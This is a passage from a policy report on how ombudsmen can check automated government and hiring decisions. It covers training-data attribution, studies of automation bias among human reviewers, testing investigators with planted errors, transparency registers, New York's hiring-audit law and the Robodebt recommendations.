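The result also depends on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 ways of scoring training examples on seven language models and five tasks. Some used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, similarity of meaning between texts, or shared words. Agreement was moderate between methods of the same type and low between methods of different types. An organisation and a complainant could therefore each choose a respectable method and get different lists of examples to blame.

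Text matching proves less. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's open language models for passages that match a model's output word for word. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone and the same sentence turns up in the training data, the ombudsman can state as a fact that the sentence was there, but not that it caused the output, because the model might have produced it from other text. Finding no match doesn't rule out the data as the source either, since the accusation may appear there in different words. The search also requires access to the training data, which most companies keep secret.

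An ombudsman can responsibly use influence scores to decide which examples to read first, especially if two different types of method point to the same ones. But the ombudsman should not use a score as grounds for naming a single document in an opinion as the cause of a decision. Looking for a single example is often a mistake anyway. If a false statement appears in 50 documents, removing one of them may not change the decision, although removing all 50 would.

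For models that score claimants and borrowers, removing a suspect batch of training data usually makes more sense. In Rotterdam, that could have meant retraining the model without the themed investigations and scoring the complainant again. If her score had fallen well below the cut-off and stayed there over several training runs, the ombudsman could have reported that she was investigated because of how the city had chosen earlier suspects.

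## How reliably human reviewers catch errors

Every check described so far depends on a person noticing an error and acting on it. So do many laws on automated decisions, which usually rely on an official who sees the machine's result shortly before deciding. Most research on such officials is discouraging, though child-protection workers in the United States have done better than a sceptic might expect. An ombudsman has more time than these officials and starts with a complaint, but none of the studies tested anyone in that position.

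### Green's objection

Ben Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". They all depend on people correcting the software's mistakes, but Green argues that most evidence suggests people can't do this reliably.

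People find it hard to judge how accurate an algorithm is, so they reject good advice and accept bad advice. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A high rate of overrides is therefore poor evidence that people are correcting errors.

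Green thinks reviewers miss errors partly because the task itself is hard. An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, and judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green also objects that human oversight protects the wrong people. It lets an agency praise its software when things go well and blame an employee when they don't. Detroit's police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, because they chose to use the system.

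Green mainly discusses people who judge an algorithm's result as it appears, but he also doubts that review after the decision works. He argues that the injured person has to request the review, the remedy may come late, and the reviewer will be no better at judging the algorithm than those people are. The first two objections apply to any ombudsman who waits for complaints. Whether the third applies depends on what the ombudsman has to judge.

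Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A reviewer checking a debt calculated by a rule-based system needs the payslips and the law, and doesn't have to predict anything. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85% of its software's fraud findings in a review of this kind. A reviewer can also check whether a learned model received the right facts about someone. But a reviewer who has to judge whether a claimant's fraud risk was really 0.8 is in the position Green describes, and would do better to test the model on many cases.

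### Would approval before use replace an ombudsman?

Green wants institutions to justify an algorithm before anyone relies on staff to supervise it. For high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by the police, however accurate the software is. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how well rigorous tests support using the algorithm.

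| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

An agency that wants people and software to work together must first show that the combination works. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, then laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. The agency would publish its case, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council has had to approve surveillance technology since 2018.

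This procedure might well have stopped Robodebt, because anyone could have compared a published account of income averaging with the benefits law. It probably would not have prevented Australia's unlawful benefit cancellations, because the law changed only after the system was in use. Approval also can't help an applicant whose file contains someone else's income.

Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an approved system, but the agencies would be checking themselves, so an outside reviewer is still necessary. The published justification would make the reviewer's job easier. For example, if an agency had promised that caseworkers would correct most false alarms, an ombudsman could check whether they did.

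His warning about false reassurance also applies to ombudsmen, as the 2017 report on Robodebt showed. An ombudsman who corrects files one by one may help keep a bad system running, so the office must be willing to recommend switching the system off.

### Experiments with bad advice

Medicine provides some of the clearest tests, because researchers can know the right answer. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, describes two. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations did harm when they came with short, easily understood explanations.

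The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discriminatory advice in an online experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do sums and play a game that measured whether they would repay a loan. They then trained models to predict who did well. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, while the "generic" ones included both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

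Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 474 had advice from a fair model, 477 from a generic one, and 460 had none. The researchers told the group with generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The professionals were still as likely to follow the generic advice as the fair advice. Those without advice tended to favour women. With fair advice this preference disappeared, and with generic advice it turned into discrimination against women.

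Yet the professionals didn't follow the models closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This is awkward for an ombudsman because staff can disagree with a system in almost half of all cases and still pass on its bias. Even a small influence in the same direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

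The professionals may have noticed the discrimination and accepted it. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and the generic models were more accurate in the researchers' own tests, at about 92% compared with 85%, so anyone who wanted to earn more had a reason to follow them. The experiment is better evidence about people's willingness to resist unfair advice than about their ability to detect a mistake. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants put their company's interests above their own idea of fairness. An internal reviewer faces the same pressure, but a public ombudsman should face much less of it.

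### Screeners who corrected faulty scores

The best-known evidence in favour of human judgement comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a learned model gave them a score between 1 and 20 for most reports. A fault in the database queries fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

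De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores using data on 11,802 reports and compared them with the staff's decisions. Among reports that showed a score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The staff had evidently found signs of danger that the score missed. When social workers visited, they offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

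Staff did less well when the score was too high. The highest-risk reports carried a flag for mandatory investigation, though a screener could close one with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 57% of the reports that the model should not have flagged, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Below the top scores, there was little sign that staff corrected scores that were too high. These errors matter most for the proposal because people who complain to an ombudsman have usually been treated too harshly.

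"Wrong" here means different from the recalculated score, which may itself have been a poor guide to the danger a child was in. Some of the falsely flagged families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff caught errors partly because they could still hear the caller's account and open the original records, and had done the job for years without a score. The researchers couldn't test these explanations because they were studying past events. Staff corrected individual cases but didn't find the cause. Their screen showed only the score, and the researchers suggest that staff might have discovered the fault if they had seen the values behind it. An ombudsman who finds a few odd scores should therefore ask for the logged input data straight away.

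Allegheny's staff also seem to have reduced racial disparities. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, repeated their earlier analysis with corrected data from the county and again found that the tool alone would have produced larger disparities than the workers did. But this is the same county and tool, so it adds little evidence about staff elsewhere.

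A randomised trial in another American county is stronger evidence. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025, revised February 2026) studied teams of about five social workers who had minutes to decide whether to investigate a family. For a random selection of families, the team could consult a machine-learning model's score predicting whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The sample size was 4,681. Teams investigated the same share of families with the score as without it, but chose them better. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Hospital records are a useful measure because the social workers did not produce them.

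The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that having the score meant they didn't have to search through a family's history and could think about what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone. The trial couldn't test that directly because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. Gaps in harm between groups of children appeared to halve, but the estimates weren't statistically significant.

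The result shows that Green's pessimism doesn't hold everywhere. He wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, and an agency that hasn't run its own trial can't rely on this one. The trial measured whether a useful score improved decisions, so an ombudsman can't use it to work out how many wrong scores the teams would have caught.

### What changes when the review comes later

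In all these studies, people saw the machine's output before they decided. An ombudsman reviews the decision afterwards, and can spend days on a file, obtain the original records and phone the person concerned. If the researchers are right about why Allegheny's screeners did well, that access should help an ombudsman even more. A complaint also gives the ombudsman a specific claim to check, and often a fact the system never received.

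Errors should be more common among complaints than among ordinary decisions, which probably also helps investigators catch them. The EDPS warns that supervisors become less vigilant when a system rarely fails. A clerk who has approved 500 correct decisions in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one, whereas an investigator opens a file because somebody says the decision is wrong.

Other differences make the later reviewer's job harder. By the time a complaint reaches the ombudsman, the organisation has usually defended its decision, perhaps after an internal review, so the ombudsman has to set aside several confident opinions as well as a score. The complainant may also misidentify the fault. For example, someone who lost a benefit may complain about a rude official when the fault is that nobody exercised the discretion the law required.

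Evidence from actual cases is mixed. When Michigan's agency re-examined fraud findings that an investigator had already handled, it reversed 44% of them. With a clearer standard and a second look, reviewers caught mistakes that their colleagues had let through. During the first Robodebt investigation, by contrast, staff in the Ombudsman's office worried about income averaging, but the acting Ombudsman left their concerns out of the report. The office needed a way for junior investigators to press a legal doubt; being better at spotting errors would not have helped.

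### Conditions that improve review

The EDPS lists conditions that make human oversight more likely to work. It focuses mostly on people who supervise a system as it runs, but much of its advice also suits an ombudsman's office. The evidence behind that advice varies a lot.

| Condition | Evidence for it | Use in an ombudsman's office |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Research on aviation links time pressure with more automation bias | Don't judge investigators by the number of files they close |
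| Authority | Cases in which managers blocked or discouraged overrides; no controlled test | Let investigators record a finding that their manager disagrees with |
| Training on real failures | Tested: exposure to failures can reduce automation bias, but training doesn't remove it | Train staff on past cases such as false debts from averaging |
| Explanations on the screen | Tested, with mixed results | Show the input data and their sources as well as the explanation |
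| Judging before seeing the result | Tested in experiments: it can improve joint decisions | Hide the score until the investigator has written a first opinion |
| Having to answer for the decision | Tested: accountability can reduce automation bias | Require signed reasons |
| A second reviewer | Recommended | Have two people judge some files separately |
| Planted errors | Airport security uses them; recommended for automated decisions | Mix files with known faults into the normal work |

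The power to change an automated decision is of little use if managers punish people for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or banned changes. The EDPS also notes that Robodebt staff had targets that prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

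Explanations of a machine's decision seem to help reviewers when the task is hard and the explanation is simple, but in other experiments they made people trust wrong advice more. To check a decision that someone's income was too high, an ombudsman is safer using the original payslip than a fluent explanation from the system.

Judging first takes the least effort of the tested measures. An investigator reads the complaint and the evidence, writes down what the decision should have been, and only then looks at the score. If the two differ, the investigator has a specific discrepancy to explain. The complainant will usually have mentioned the outcome, so the investigator will rarely be unaware of it, but a colleague can remove the score and the organisation's reasons from the file. Judging first works well for questions the documents can answer, but poorly for predictions, because the investigator's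 own guess may be worse than the model's.

A second reviewer should work without knowing the first reviewer's opinion, because someone who only countersigns a colleague's finding may defer to the colleague just as the colleague deferred to the machine.

*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. The professionals had asked for this feedback, but the experiment didn't test whether it helps.

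How often staff agree with a system is easy to count, but it doesn't show how independently they judge unless someone also knows which recommendations were wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That could be automation bias, but it could also be good judgement if the system were right 95% of the time.

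### Planting known errors

Airports test their screeners with software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells the screeners whether they caught them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends a similar method for automated decisions, but gives no figures on how many planted threats screeners find or on whether the method improves other kinds of review.

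An ombudsman's office could test how reliably its investigators catch errors by planting copies of closed cases among their real files, with a detail changed in some of the copies. A colleague would add the copies and remove them before any letter went out. Suppose the office plants 400 files in a year, 200 with a known error and 200 without. Investigators catch 140 of the 200 errors, or 70%, and overturn 20 of the 200 correct decisions, or 10%. The test includes correct decisions because an investigator who overturned everything would catch every error.

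In the same year, the investigators review 1,000 real decisions and overturn 160. The office can use both rates to estimate how many of the 1,000 were really wrong:

errors = (*R* − *f* × *N*) ÷ (*c* − *f*)

The number of wrong decisions is (*R* − *fN*) ÷ (*c* − *f*), where *R* is the number of decisions investigators overturned, *N* the number they reviewed, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct decisions they wrongly overturn. Here that gives (160 − 100) ÷ (0.7 − 0.1), or about 100 wrong decisions. The investigators caught 70 of these, missed 30, and overturned 90 decisions that had been right. More than half of their reversals were therefore mistakes, although they seemed to do fairly well on the planted files.

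The estimate is rough because the 10%, measured on 200 correct files, has a margin of error of about four percentage points. If the true figure were 6%, the same 160 reversals would imply about 156 wrong decisions, and if it were 14%, only about 36. The method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. Most people will notice a date of birth in the future, but fewer will notice a debt that follows the staff manual and breaks the law, so the office should plant some of those too.

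The office can use the same files to measure automation bias. It shows investigators the machine's wrong result in 100 randomly chosen faulty files and hides it in the other 100. If investigators catch 60 errors in the first group and 80 in the second, seeing the result has lowered their detection rate by 20 percentage points.

These tests work only if somebody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that the unbiased outcome is often uncertain, for example when people disagree about what counts as fair hiring. It concludes that expert testimony is, for now, the only workable way to prove that automation bias influenced a reviewer. Planted errors therefore work best when they are wrong facts, outdated rules or scores that belong to somebody else. The Allegheny fault, which fed wrong facts into the model, was an accidental test of this kind, but an agency should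 not repeat it on families who don't know they are in an experiment.

### Workload and the reviewer's own use of AI

Ombudsmen may soon have less time for careful review. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, received 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, and attributed part of the rise to AI tools. If staffing had stayed the same, the average time available for each complaint would have fallen by about 35%. The real effect depends on how many complaints the office can reject within minutes as outside its remit.

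More complaints are partly good news, because a chatbot can help people who struggle with official letters, and who seldom reach an ombudsman, to write a clear complaint. But it can also produce ten pages of irrelevant law or cite a judgment that doesn't exist, which an investigator then has to check.

An office under this pressure will be tempted to let AI sort or summarise its complaints. Its investigators would then be as prone to automation bias as the officials they investigate. If a summary of a benefits complaint leaves out that the person worked for only half the year, an investigator who reads the summary first may never ask about it. The office needs rules for itself, and the experiments suggest what some of them should be:

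- An investigator reads the original complaint before any summary of it.
- A person decides whether to reject a complaint, and the office regularly checks a random sample of those that the software ranked as unimportant.
- The office keeps a log of what the software received and returned, and tells complainants that it uses such software.
- Confidential files don't go to an outside service that may keep them or train on them.
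- Staff test the summaries with planted omissions before relying on them.

An office should also avoid using a supplier's model to judge a complaint about that supplier's model. Two copies of one system are likely to miss the same errors, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that the decision was right.

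## How findings are published and what follows from them

An ombudsman who finds a fault has to explain it to several audiences, who need different details. Suppose a city housing office uses rule-based software to work out how much help poorer tenants get with their rent. One tenant complains that her payment is too low, and the ombudsman finds that the software uses the rent on file on 1 April and ignores any increase later in the year.

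The ombudsman should tell the tenant first. Her letter can include all her own data, and it explains what went wrong, how much the office owes her and what she can do if she disagrees. The office gets the most technical account, with the faulty rule, the software version and test cases that reproduce the error. A public report then explains the problem to everyone else, including tenants who never complained.

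Many public ombudsmen can also report to parliament. This matters most when an agency refuses to act, because members can question the minister or change the law. Journalists summarize the report for people who won't read it. These summaries can contain mistakes, as with the misread footnote mark in the Australian report on benefit cancellations, so it helps to publish the main figures in a separate table. Six months or a year later, the ombudsman's staff draw a new sample of payments and check that the software now uses the right rent.

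### What the public version leaves out

The ombudsman normally decides what to remove from the public report, within legal limits and after hearing from the agency and any supplier.

The ombudsman removes personal data before publishing a report, but deleting names may not be enough. If a report mentions a deaf widower in a village of 300 people, his neighbours will know who he is. The ombudsman can combine small groups or write "fewer than ten" instead of an exact number.

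A supplier may also want to protect trade secrets. It should have to identify particular passages and explain what harm publishing them would do, since a company that can mark a whole report as confidential has no reason to be selective. The housing report can state that the software ignored rent increases without printing any code. For a learned model, the ombudsman can usually publish the list of inputs and the error rates without publishing the model's parameters.

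Agencies sometimes object that publication would help people cheat. This objection is weak for the rules of a benefit, because a tenant who learns that a rent increase raises her payment, and truthfully reports one, is using the law as intended. It is much stronger for a model that selects claims for fraud checks. If people learn that it never selects claims below €500, some will keep false claims just under that amount. The ombudsman can withhold the threshold and still publish how often the model flags honest people. The ombudsman should decide what to withhold, because an agency would be tempted to call anything embarrassing sensitive. The report should state what sort of material is missing and why.

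Organisations rarely publish their internal reviews, and they tell the person who objected only the result. This is defensible, because employees may write more frankly if claimants' lawyers won't read the report. But other people with the same problem then don't hear about it, and outsiders can't distinguish an organisation that corrects its faults from one that ignores them. Organisations could at least publish how many people objected each year, how many decisions their reviewers overturned and which faults they fixed.

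### What a useful report contains

A reader needs enough detail to judge how far to trust the conclusion. The housing report might contain the following, with invented figures.

| Item | Entry in the housing report |
|---|---|
| System | Rule-based software that calculates rent support |
| Version | 4.2 |
| Period | Decisions made from 1 April to 30 September 2025 |
| Data seen | Decision logs and rent records for all 24,000 households; the regulations; the programmers' business rules |
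| Tests done | Recalculation by hand of 300 randomly chosen decisions |
| Tests not done | Whether landlords reported rents correctly; whether eligible tenants failed to apply |
| Error rate | 36 of 300, or 12%, give or take 3.7 percentage points |
| People affected | 2,710 households, found by searching the records for rent increases after 1 April |
| Remedy | Back payment without a new claim; corrected rule; new sample after six months |

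Searching the records finds every affected household, so the sample is mainly for checking for other faults. With a learned model, the number affected will often remain an estimate. The report should then also describe the training data, what the labels meant and how the error rate differed between groups.

A published report must list the tests that nobody did, though this is probably the part an organisation would most like to omit. Without it, readers may take silence as approval, as happened with the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 report on Robodebt.

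### People have to know that a system exists

A tenant who doesn't know that software calculated her payment can still complain that it is too low, but she is unlikely to ask which rule the software applied. Governments often don't tell people that a decision was automated. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 federal agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. It published the results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

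| What the agency published about automated decisions | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Stated that it uses them | 4 |
| Mentioned them without confirming that it uses them | 9 |
| Nothing | 10 |
| Guidelines or a policy on using them | 0 |

The first three rows add up to 23. An agency may have the power to automate decisions and never use it, so the figures don't show that 19 agencies were hiding something. The OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could find out through simple searches, which is a sensible test for this purpose, and didn't ask the agencies themselves. It also found outside evidence that some of the agencies that disclosed nothing were probably using automation. One calculated fees automatically in its online portal, but its public statement on AI covered only what it did not use AI for.

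The four agencies that disclosed their use included Services Australia, which had cancelled people's benefits unlawfully, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the aged-care tool whose explanations the Commonwealth Ombudsman later criticised. So even the most open agencies gave people too little information to check a decision. The review also withheld the names of the other 19 agencies, so anyone who wants to identify them has to repeat the searches.

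Under section 10 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act, an agency may not disadvantage someone by applying an unpublished rule if that person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about it. For example, if an agency's software rejected forms that lacked a certain document, and the agency had not published that requirement, an applicant could rely on this section, but only after discovering the rule.

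Searching websites will miss systems that agencies never mention. The New South Wales Ombudsman, working with researchers from an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, asked public bodies directly about their systems. NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the public sector* (2024) went to the state parliament on 8 March 2024 and listed 275 systems. That count includes systems that agencies only planned to use, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024).

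The true number is probably higher. Cyber Security Connect reports that only about a quarter of the state's 439 public bodies took part, and that a search of websites, purchasing records and other public sources found 702 more possible systems. Nobody confirmed that all 702 make or support decisions, so adding them to the 275 would give a misleading total. Brookes noted in *Automated decisioning sweeps across NSW govt* that agencies in the state then had no general duty to disclose automated decisions, even when giving a person reasons for one.

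### Public registers

A permanent register should be more useful than an occasional count if agencies keep it up to date. The Dutch government opened its Algorithm Register in December 2022. In Britain, public bodies fill in a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, and the government publishes the completed records online.

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
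| Who enters systems | National bodies, provinces, municipalities and others | Mainly central government; other public bodies may take part |
| Obligation | Began as voluntary, with central government committing itself to register its more important systems | Government policy for central departments since 2024, without a statute behind it |
| Systems covered | Learned models and rule-based systems that affect people | Both kinds, if they significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly |
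| Typical entry | Purpose, legal basis, data and human involvement | Purpose, owner, data, human involvement and risks |

The Dutch register usefully includes many municipalities, which make a large share of the decisions about welfare. The British template covers in more detail how a tool fits into a decision. Both started badly. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported in 2024 that only about 5% of the 433 AI systems it had counted in central government were in the register. In November that year *The Guardian* found that no Whitehall department had published a record since the government made publication compulsory. Both registers have grown since, but their growth doesn't show how many systems are still missing.

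Public bodies write their own register entries, so an ombudsman should check them for accuracy. Comparing a register with purchasing records, as the New South Wales researchers did with their survey, would be an easy way to find systems missing from it. Neither register would have helped the man whom Svea Ekonomi refused credit, because they don't cover private lenders.

### New York's attempt to force publication

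New York City went further and required private employers to publish findings. The council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* in November of that year, and the city began to enforce it in July 2023. The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to help choose whom to hire or promote. It probably does not cover simple written rules, such as rejecting anyone without a work permit.

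An employer using such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and post a summary of the results on its website. For each sex and ethnic group, the summary includes the share of people the tool selected and an impact ratio, which is that share divided by the highest share selected from any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. The employer must also notify applicants that it uses the tool. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

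Few employers posted audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, 155 students acting as job seekers checked the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

The 95% may not all have broken the law, because some employers don't use such tools and others may have sent the notice by email. The city's rules are also easy to avoid, because they cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own hiring process. British employers similarly told the ICO that their software merely supported a manager. Wright and colleagues point out that outsiders can count only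 the employers that comply.

An employer may also decide that it is safer not to publish an audit. A year of maximum penalties for one continuing violation comes to $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published audit could cost much more. Employers with bad results therefore have more reason to withhold them, so the published audits may make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

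### What the published audits revealed

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. The city kept no central collection, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could compare the two without a saved copy.

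The law requires the date when the employer first used the tool, but 86% of the audits omitted it, and 62% left the job concerned unclear. The law also lets an auditor combine data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. Some auditors used invented data, and at least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, so their audits do not measure how the tool treats real people.

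Less obviously, missing information about applicants could make the impact ratio misleading. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the tool may also have scored 50 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or about 27%. The men's rate would still be 50%, so the women's impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool instead selected all 50 women, their rate would be 90 ÷ 150, or 60%, and the ratio would rise to 1.2.

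Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing people won't all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing people resembled the others, the share fell to 28%. A published ratio can therefore look reassuring mainly because the employer doesn't know which groups its applicants belong to.

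They recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for every tool. These cheap changes would also make ombudsmen's reports easier to use, but they wouldn't help identify employers that publish nothing. Only an inspector with access to the hiring records could do that.

### Who checks the enforcer?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is responsible for enforcing the law. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

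The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and in testimony on a later bill it said it hadn't received a significant number about the law. The comptroller's staff found one possible reason when they called the city's general hotline, posing as people with complaints about hiring software. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. An office that receives few complaints should make such test calls before concluding that few people have a problem.

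The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one breach. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches. Nobody had proved these, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases. All 32 companies had already published an audit, so neither review covered employers that used a tool without publishing one.

The comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part, promising better complaint handling and more technical help. But it declined, citing limited resources, to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches without them, so enforcement still depended on complaints, its main weakness. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these bias audits and would benefit from it.

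The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to companies, describes a policy statement from the autumn of 2026 on harmful uses of algorithms. The department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. The new staff could correct the poor technical reviews, but they will find silent employers only if the department looks for them.

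### What the Robodebt inquiry wanted

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made two recommendations in 2023 that address these problems in government. The first asked the Australian government to consider a single legal framework for automated services. Under it, people affected by a decision would have a clear way to seek review. Departments would explain on their websites, in plain language, that they automate decisions and how the process works, and would make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts.

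The second was to consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It would examine the technology as well as fairness, bias and how easily people can use the service.

The first recommendation would have helped a great deal against Robodebt, because it would have made the averaging rule public. It would help less with a learned model, because an expert who has only the algorithm can't tell whom the training data left out. The auditing body could demand those data. It could also inspect a system before complaints arrive. An ombudsman with own-motion powers may do this too, but often lacks the staff. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could take on this work if the government paid for statisticians and engineers, though the government could just as easily add the duty without funding it.

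The government announced a federal framework in July 2026, three years after the commission reported. The Information Commissioner had supported a consistent legal framework in the OAIC's *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*. The announcement does not by itself bind agencies, but they have more definite duties under two other laws.

The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish the information they use to make decisions. The OAIC considers that this includes their use of automation, while the Attorney-General's Department, which is responsible for the framework, says more cautiously that the Act "may require disclosure". After its January review, the OAIC promised to state this explicitly in its guidelines, and it issued a new version, *Part 13 Information Publication Scheme* (2026), in July. During the consultation, the Department of Education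 had asked it to keep the extra administrative work appropriate and well targeted. The request is fair, but describing a benefit calculator on a website should take far less work than correcting thousands of wrong payments.

The second duty comes from privacy law and starts on 10 December 2026. Gliddon and Pollock (2026) explain in *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* that privacy policies will have to list the kinds of personal information that computer programs use, and the types of decisions they make, if those decisions could significantly affect people. The duty applies to many companies as well as to government, and to written rules as well as learned models. Publishing this information in privacy policies is a weakness because few people read them, and a person can't learn from a general list that software refused her application. Neither duty creates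 the auditing body that the Royal Commission proposed.

### Recommendations or orders

A Polish company complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, after applying for money from an EU programme for innovative small firms. It said the outside experts who assessed its bid had used AI tools in a way that made the evaluation unfair, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation*. Anjinho asked the European Commission and its agency what rules the experts had to follow and whether they had to disclose their use of AI. She also planned to inspect documents.

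On 30 October 2026 the European Ombudswoman asked the Commission to improve how it records experts' use of AI in evaluating bids (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use in evaluation*, 2026). Without a record of who used which tool on which bid, a rejected company can only guess whether AI was used on its bid, and an investigator has little to examine. The experts' tools were presumably learned models such as chatbots, but checking the record requires no access to a model or its training data. A year from now, the Ombudsman's staff could pick 50 evaluations at random and check whether each has this record.

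The Commission doesn't have to agree with the Ombudsman's findings. *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, in The Brussels Times, describes its response in an unrelated case about rushed legislation. The Commission accepted that it should record and explain exceptions to its rules, and said it would reflect on being more open. The Ombudsman called the reply constructive overall and planned to study it, together with the complainants' comments, before publishing final conclusions. Because a promise to reflect doesn't commit the Commission to any change, those conclusions should state which changes it has made.

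One good reason to leave an ombudsman without power to give orders is that an opinion requires less procedure. An office that can fine a company or reverse a decision has to give the other side a full hearing and a right of appeal. The Dutch case against Uber, which led to a fine of €825 million, took six years and is now under appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on Australia's benefit cancellations six months after announcing its investigation, though the two cases are too different to compare directly.

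Officials may be more open with an ombudsman who can't punish them, though one department still withheld legal advice about Robodebt. An advisory office can criticise a decision that was lawful but unreasonable, which a court would often have to let stand. Publicity can also influence people who do have power, as when Australia's Senate backed a bill to let assessors override the aged-care software.

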